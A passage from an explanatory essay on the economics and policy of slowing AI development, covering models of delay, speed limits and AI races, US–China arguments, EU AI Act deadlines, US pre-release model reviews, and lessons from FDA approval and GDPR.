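The 5-point gain depends on Gan's assumption that each advance is equally risky at any speed. If hurried advances are riskier, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn they may be, rushing could reduce safety overall.

Gan also assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing whatever the company does. In the safest version of learn-then-replay, it grows 32-fold in 30 months while the company sells nothing. Investors might not pay for that, so a government might have to. But such fast growth is not necessary, because by Gan's formula a fixed stock of chips would raise the productivity the policy requires by only about 13 percent.

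### Learning by waiting

In Gan's analysis, the government knows how dangerous each AI model is and needs time to reduce the danger. Other economists study cases where people don't know whether a technology is dangerous and can use the time to find out.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back, and they suffer damage from then on. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

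In their example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent. If one happens, it comes after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times what those sectors produce. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how many sectors should use the new technology if no disaster has happened yet.

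| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using it, at 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and accelerate as confidence grows. After the first two decades or so, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly than a less powerful one. Its greater power would make a disaster worse, and the damage would keep growing as the technology improved. Its long-run benefits would also be so large that reaching them a few years late would sacrifice relatively little. In the published article, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to technologies whose potential damage is large.

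The very long waits depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The two technologies start out equally good, so the planner gives up almost nothing by avoiding the new one in the first years. A technology that is already much better than the old one would be worth adopting sooner. The planner also discounts the future at 4 percent a year, barely more than the 3.8 percent at which the faster technology improves, so permanent damage centuries from now strongly affects the decision.

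In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage to others. A government can improve on this by temporarily keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm. This restriction is much narrower than a general pause, but it requires the government to know which sectors those are.

### Learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they acknowledge that people might learn more from early use. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that learning from use can reverse their conclusion.

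*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models two periods in which people discover AI's harms only by using it. The more widely they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but causes damage of 3 if it turns out to be harmful. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, AI would be worth using only if the chance of harm were below one in three.

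Now suppose that people can learn from use and can withdraw AI if it does harm. At a 40 percent chance of harm, they expect to lose 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 60 percent chance that AI proves harmless and brings 0.9 in the second, which is worth 0.54 on average. The trial is worthwhile even though they expect AI to do more harm than good at first. They should run it at any chance of harm up to 49 percent. (A sign error in the general formula in Gans's January 2024 draft would raise that limit to 90 percent.)

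The next table shows the best share of the economy to use AI in the first period, in the model, when the chance of harm is slightly below or slightly above one in three. In both cases, laboratory tests detect 80 percent of harms.

| How people learn | Can they withdraw AI? | 25% chance of harm | 36% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot learn | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
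| From use | No | 78% | 44% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

If people can learn only by using a system, some use is worthwhile in every case here, even when adoption can't be reversed. Good laboratory tests strengthen the case for waiting, especially when adoption is permanent. So two people who agree about an AI system's likely harms can still disagree about delay if only one of them thinks tests will reveal those harms.

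Testing before release works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in the laboratory as outside it. It works less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes also emerged on the road.

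Gans's argument is strong for harms of this kind, which build up gradually and leave time to respond. Like the case for releasing self-driving cars early, it does not apply to a loss of human control. Tests on unreleased models are imperfect, but they are the only safe way to learn about that danger.

Governments can also spend money to limit the damage, for instance on retraining or cyber-security. Gans finds that when people can withdraw AI, such spending weakens the case for rapid release as a way to learn, because discovering the harm early is worth less if the harm would be milder.

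### A speed limit

In practice, people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and the company that builds it usually knows more than the government does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works under these conditions. In their model, the company also takes more risk than society would like, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. The government doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how much risk it wants to take.

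They propose capping how far the company may scale up its technology in each period. The government sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge and had only public information. The company may go slower but not faster, and the government revises the cap as new evidence arrives. For example, the government might let a company offer a new AI agent to a million people this quarter and three million the next, but cancel the increase if serious problems appear.

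Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any system of taxes, guarantees society a better result in the worst case than a cap does. If the company knows nothing that the government doesn't, it expands to the cap, which is what the government would have chosen. If the company holds back, it must have a reason, such as a worrying test result or the hope of learning more. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, that reason should make society hesitate too. A tax gives no such assurance, because a company that expects large enough profits will pay it.

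Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the government would never have a reason to abandon halfway, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. A company that expects the government to back down has less reason to obey.

The result still holds if people use the time to build defences, so that a dangerous technology may gradually become safe. But it does not determine how high the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the pause proposed in 2023 now looks premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful models, which have not caused significant harm. They leave open whether any limit is justified yet.

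The guarantee also concerns only the worst case, and a policy with the best worst case may do much less well on average than another policy. If a company has excellent private evidence that its product is safe, the speed limit still holds it back until the government has evidence of its own. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a competitor moves ahead while that company waits.

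## What happens when rivals do not slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather slow down may fail to do so.

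### Racing at a loss

Formal models of the problem go back at least to 2016, when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described a race between several teams to build the first AI. A team could improve its chance of winning by neglecting safety, and the winner's level of safety determined the risk for everyone.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also accounts for the number of competitors and their resources. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

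When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them still race, although achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that succeeds.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the winner gains 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. The winner can expect

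0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5,

so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the catastrophe and gives up the prize, so it can expect −15. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

An executive in this position could sincerely warn of extinction, ask for regulation and keep building advanced AI. The model does not show that any actual executive is sincere, because one who only wanted favourable rules might behave the same way.

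Whether a government can lower the risk by restricting chips also depends on the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, and they raise the risk when there are many firms. When there are few, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk, so a restriction could backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes slow its competitors by convincingly committing to caution, and that a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

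Adding competitors does not always make a race more dangerous. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), two is usually the most dangerous number. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make a player more competitive, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk for everyone. A player who is stricter than the rest loses ground without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally lax, at a level that depends on the most reckless of them.

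With more players, slightly loosening safety precautions is less likely to change who wins, so each player has less reason to do it. By Polborn's formula, however, adding a third player to a two-player race makes it more dangerous unless the most reckless player fears catastrophe more than it values victory. The number of competitors alone therefore doesn't determine how risky a race is.

### How much each motive matters

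*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the motives for racing. It uses the same setting as Gan's work on the value of delay, with three companies, a period of rapid progress that lasts 18 months at full speed, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

Each company asks how much one more month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard to be worth accepting. The answer has three parts:

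- Impatience accounts for 0.0025, because later profits are worth less.
- Shared danger adds 0.005. A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each counts only its own loss.
- The prize adds 0.075, because an earlier arrival improves a company's chance of leading the market.

The total is 0.0825, about 33 times what the companies would require if a common rule slowed them all equally. Under such a rule, no company would lose its place in the race by waiting, so impatience would be the only motive left for rushing. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes one motive or both. The length in the third row follows from Gan's formula.

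| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

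Removing the prize alone closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already count all the danger they add, removing the prize closes only the last 39 percent. The average of the two figures is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Removing the prize first has a larger effect because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to the prize.

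These shares are less informative than they look. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The calculation therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for companies to race that fast, but not whether it matters that much. The common rule also maximizes the companies' own expected value and leaves out customers who would wait almost six years.

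If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is a substantial gain for the world, but only about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula, the cautious company's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent.

More productive safety research can also lead companies to race faster. In Gan's analysis, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

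In the model, the race also slows if every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research moves all of them closer to danger, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When restraint can last

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Only development creates a hazard, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep their profits. While the hazard is small, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the hazard exceeds the rate at which further development would raise a firm's profits, each firm prefers to stop if the other does.

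If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past that point. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and have no reason to continue alone. If they see them only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind in the meantime, and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, both firms may race until a disaster happens.

Distrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the outcome depends on the average time it takes to notice that a rival has stopped:

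- Between 2.3 and 4 years, willing firms may stop together, but they may also race forever.
- Between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race forever.
- Below seven months, stopping first can be worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow.

Faster detection makes things worse at first because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. In this example, an 8 percent chance is enough to make the firms hold back only because racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year.

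The result also changes if a dangerous technology stays dangerous after development ends. A high but steady risk then gives firms no reason to stop, since stopping would not remove it. Raising the risk at every stage by the same amount even prolongs the race, because firms then have less future value to lose.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and resume development, and calculate how long a firm can hide its progress before mutual restraint breaks down. The table applies their formula to invented numbers. Progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 percent. Safety advances at half of capability's top speed, and firms discount the future at 10 percent.

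| Yearly hazard once capability outruns safety | Longest secrecy that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 2% | None; firms race even if nothing is hidden |
| 3% | 6 months |
| 4% | 19 months |
| 5% | 31 months |
| 15% or more | Any length |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms will hold back from a very dangerous technology anyway, and if they see little danger they will race even when rivals can watch them. At moderate levels of danger, outside evaluators who can see unreleased models could make restraint possible by shortening the time a firm can race unnoticed.

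### Races in the laboratory

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

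The player in front won a prize of 100, while a single round paid between 0.6 and 2.4. But the winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The temptation to choose Unsafe is strong even at 90 percent. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a race, they split the prize and get 59 each. A player who switches to Unsafe once wins the whole prize but has a 10 percent chance of losing it, so can expect about 99. If both choose Unsafe every time, each can expect less than 7.

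Participants often chose Unsafe at every level of risk. The planned comparison found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In the fullest analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after the rival had chosen it.

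The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. The experiment varied only the maximum risk, so these other patterns are correlations that still need to be tested experimentally.

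The results apply only partly to AI companies. They make it plausible that one company's haste encourages another's, but the game leaves out the danger that makes an AI race a public concern. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and losers kept their earnings however recklessly they had played, so no player had to decide whether to risk a disaster that would also hurt their rival.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language model endpoints and added races with three to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game, and found that some could recall the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving the models the correct arithmetic, or relabelling the two actions, could change what they did next.

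Models that chose Unsafe about equally often reacted very differently to their rivals and to their own position, and adding players had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested. Renaming a button could change a model's strategy, so the results are weak evidence of how a company's board would act.

### How much time does a lead buy?

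A company or country can slow down and stay ahead if the delay is shorter than its lead. The best Chinese models are generally thought to be only months behind the best American ones. A promise to finish development no more than 12 months late, as in Gan's earlier example, would therefore guarantee staying ahead only if the lead were at least a year.

Even a short lead can be useful. The table applies Gan's formula for an early pause. It assumes that the leader spends its whole lead on ordinary safety research before the dangerous period begins, and that its rival adds no danger.

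| Lead spent on a pause | Chance of catastrophe, if 75% without a pause | Chance of catastrophe, if 25% without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 66% | 20% |
| 6 months | 57% | 16% |
| 12 months | 40% | 10% |

If the leader pauses while its rival continues, it uses up its lead. Once the rival has caught up, any further delay puts the leader behind unless both slow down.

Whether the rival can then move ahead depends partly on how it caught up. Developers can copy published methods or train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. A rival that relies on distillation can keep closing the gap during a pause, because the leader's released models are still available, but it would find it harder to surpass them. So the more Chinese progress depends on American models, the smaller the risk that China overtakes the United States during an American pause. Outsiders can't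 easily measure that dependence, because developers seldom disclose all their training data.

### The argument over China

Many people who want the United States to race accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that a Chinese victory would be worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that rejects this conclusion, quotes one of its defenders, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". He expected any arms-control agreement to be extremely unstable in a close race, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it.

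Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked. But if building superintelligence amounts to using it, a country that keeps a promise not to build it has nothing to retaliate with when a rival cheats. Ash thinks restraint would make sense only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50 percent.

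On this view, each country does better by building AI whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The essay tests the claim with a simple model. Let W be the gain from winning with AI under control, D the damage if the winner loses control of it, and p the chance of that happening. If neither country builds, both get zero. A country that builds while the other holds back can expect

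(1 − p) × W − p × D.

Cheating is therefore a bad bet if p is greater than W / (W + D). If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or higher.

Above the threshold, the race becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other will help. Likewise, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to build if the other builds. An agreement can then hold without punishments if each side can be sure the other is keeping it.

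The same payoffs show how sure a country must be. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, it should hold back when the chance that its rival is also holding back is at least

(1 − p) × W / (p × D).

The table assumes that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
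| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

Ash's fear of losing matters more here than the essay suggests. It does not change the threshold, but it raises the confidence a country needs. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a country that expected a 20 percent risk would need to be 62 percent confident instead of 44 percent. Both governments must also believe in the danger, because one that put the risk at 2 percent would still gain by cheating.

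Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They also think supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits, and conclude that racing is not even in the racer's own interest. Their point about the rival's response is a good answer to anyone who treats the rival's plans as fixed, but it is weaker when the rival has already decided to race, because restraint would not change its mind.

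*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race could increase the danger. The race would leave less time and money for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Officials who cannot accept falling behind might also tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice in 1942, when the United States feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Some colleagues worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton decided to stop the project if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the work continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the physicists' model could have been wrong. Even so, Compton had set a limit at which he would stop, although he believed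 he was racing Hitler.

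## Can governments keep up, and what does their caution cost?

Compton could set a limit because he was helping to run the project. A government that wants to limit the risks AI companies take has to pass a law, or stretch an existing one, and then find people who can enforce it. AI keeps improving in the meantime. Once the rules take effect, they slow down companies and their customers too.

### Too early or too late

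In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described why new technologies are hard to control. At first a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives examples of legislation that came too early. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it irrelevant. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed by the governor, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators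 would have needed another one to correct the threshold.

Waiting for proof is risky when a technology grows exponentially. Winter and Bullock note that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year. At that rate, an industry grows about ninefold in ten years. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, a pace that produces a ninefold increase in less than two years.

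By Amodei's account, binding AI rules were premature in 2024 and overdue by the middle of 2026, which left governments little time to act. He recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected detailed safety laws to miss the most important dangers, so it supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. In 2026 he wants compulsory testing, and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Amodei has a commercial interest in compulsory testing, because an established company like Anthropic can afford tests that might be too expensive for a new competitor.

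### Europe's moving deadlines

The European Union acted early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The table combines the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the growth in AI capability, assuming the seven-month doubling continues.

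| Date | What begins to apply | Length of tasks AI can complete (August 2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | 1.8 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 3.3 |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | 11 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing (originally August 2026) | 50 |
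| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | 115 |

The EU postponed the last two dates through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for hiring, education and policing were due to apply. By the time those rules apply, AI should be able to complete tasks almost five times as long as it could on the original date.

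That comparison makes the delay look somewhat worse than it is. A hiring program can be unfair regardless of how long a software task the newest model can finish. Capability matters most for frontier models, and the duties for their developers began on schedule.

But the instructions for carrying out those duties were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists several missed deadlines. The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and only 23 days before the duties began. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but about a year later only some had told the Commission whom to contact.

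Technical standards are also late. The Act requires companies to manage risks and use suitable data, but leaves standards bodies to define what that means for a particular system. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, cite surveys in which companies say they hesitate to invest because they cannot tell what the law requires. They also argue that some uncertainty is useful, because regulators and developers learn what a rule should mean by trying to apply it. If lawmakers fixed every detail now, they would do so before learning much.

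The postponement makes job applicants and people whom the police monitor wait 16 more months for the Act's protections, but companies no longer have to follow rules before anyone has explained how. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU took only about nine months to turn the proposed amendment into law. That is fast for the EU, but at the assumed rate, the tasks AI can complete become about 2.4 times as long in that time.

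### America's voluntary reviews

The American government moved faster in 2026 and with far less warning. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model highly capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release and planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, but called it off about three hours beforehand.

President Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to the legal publication Lawfare, his former adviser David Sacks had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that officials then cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

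Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It lets the head of the National Security Agency decide, with the help of a classified test, which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order also bars its use as a basis for compulsory licensing.

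Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5, to the public that week. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company objected but took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

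The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). After two weeks it allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

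On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for an order. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch.

Critics on the left and right call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as an involuntary approval system in practice. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. He says that no single step created this system, but that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will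 treat the government's next request as an order.

The system resembles licensing in its effects, although there is a legal argument against calling it that. Compulsory licensing needs a basis in law, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system without one. But the Commerce Department used existing export-control law to take a model away from the public within days of its release.

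Federal review of AI models lacks the features that make licensing predictable, such as public criteria and a clear route of appeal. The government finished its review framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

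Each delay was short. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was in limited release for at least 12. If every new model had to wait 30 days, customers would always be a month behind, but the gap would not grow.

Uncertainty may do more harm. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions that companies cannot predict. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests. Other developers can learn little from that statement about what to fix. RANE warns that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. That is a forecast, but a foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight has an obvious reason to want a second supplier.

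### When the evaluator runs out of time

A deadline limits how long a review can delay a model, but its effect depends on what happens if the evaluator misses it. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

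Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a rule is weakest when the evaluator is busiest. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on staffing. Suppose each test takes one team three weeks, so a team can test about 17 models a year, and developers finish models at evenly spaced intervals.

| New models a year | Test teams | Untested releases a year, if a missed deadline means "go" | Wait for a test after one year, if it means "stop" |
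|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | None | None |
| 30 | 1 | 13 | 9 months |
| 60 | 2 | 26 | 9 months |
| 60 | 4 | None | None |

With enough teams, the two rules delay a model equally. With too few, the first rule allows dangerous models to be released untested, and the second creates a pause that nobody voted for. AI that speeds up AI research could move an evaluator from the first row to the third even if its budget stayed the same.

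Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically. That would help when several companies finish models in the same week, but not if the evaluator is always short of staff.

Money alone may not solve the problem either. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies funding for CAISI of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks the main constraints are hiring experts, who can earn much more at AI companies, and building secure facilities for classified tests. Computing power matters less, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan adds, government staff might be able to do the tests sooner than a new industry of private auditors could.

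Amodei proposes stronger powers that would let the government block a model, or withdraw one already in use, if outside testers found unacceptable risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control or automated AI research. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release the model anyway but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary harms, but as Khan notes, liability cannot undo a catastrophe.

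### What slow approval costs patients

American drug regulators have already tried hiring more reviewers and setting deadlines. In 1992, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to try to decide on most applications within a set time. Unlike OpenAI's plan, this arrangement did not let a product go on sale just because the regulator missed a deadline.

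Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated what patients gained and lost from the faster reviews. They valued patients' earlier access to new drugs and converted that value into years of life, which gave a gain of 140,000 to 310,000 years. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, patients lost no more than about 56,000 years of life. Faster review therefore saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as were lost.

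*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved at those times went on to have more safety warnings and withdrawals. Haste may not explain the whole difference, because difficult applications may also take longer to decide. But the result suggests that it is risky to give an AI evaluator a deadline without enough staff.

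The best level of caution also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm from approving a bad drug against the harm from rejecting a good one. They found that the conventional trial standard, which gives a drug that does not work a 2.5 percent chance of passing, was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. They calculated that the chance causing the least overall harm was 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

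The same reasoning supports lighter checks on an AI tool when it helps patients who lack other treatments than when it adds a small convenience. It works less well for frontier models, whose worst failures would be irreversible. Scientists also test a drug as a fixed compound. Another Just Security article notes that an AI model's behavior, by contrast, depends on later training, how people use it and what other systems it connects to, and that the tests for harm are in dispute.

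Drug approval is also too slow to copy for AI. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. If a frontier model took that long, newer models would be able to handle tasks thousands of times as long as those it could complete by the time it was approved.

Amodei worries more that regulators will delay drugs and other products developed with AI than that they will overlook the risks of those products. He wants drug agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or AI-based comparison groups in place of some trial volunteers. Agencies could set those standards without approving any drug on weaker evidence.

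### What a privacy law did to new apps

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how a broad technology law can reduce the number of products available. It took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies collect and use personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

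Many of those apps may have had few users. But developers and investors cannot reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so a law that discourages half of all attempts probably prevents some successes. Janssen and colleagues modeled how people choose apps and why developers create them, and calculated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

That figure leaves out the value of better privacy, so it does not show that the law did more harm than good. Other changes in the app market around the same time could also have affected the results. Still, anyone who claims that broad technology rules cost almost nothing should have to explain such a large fall in new apps.

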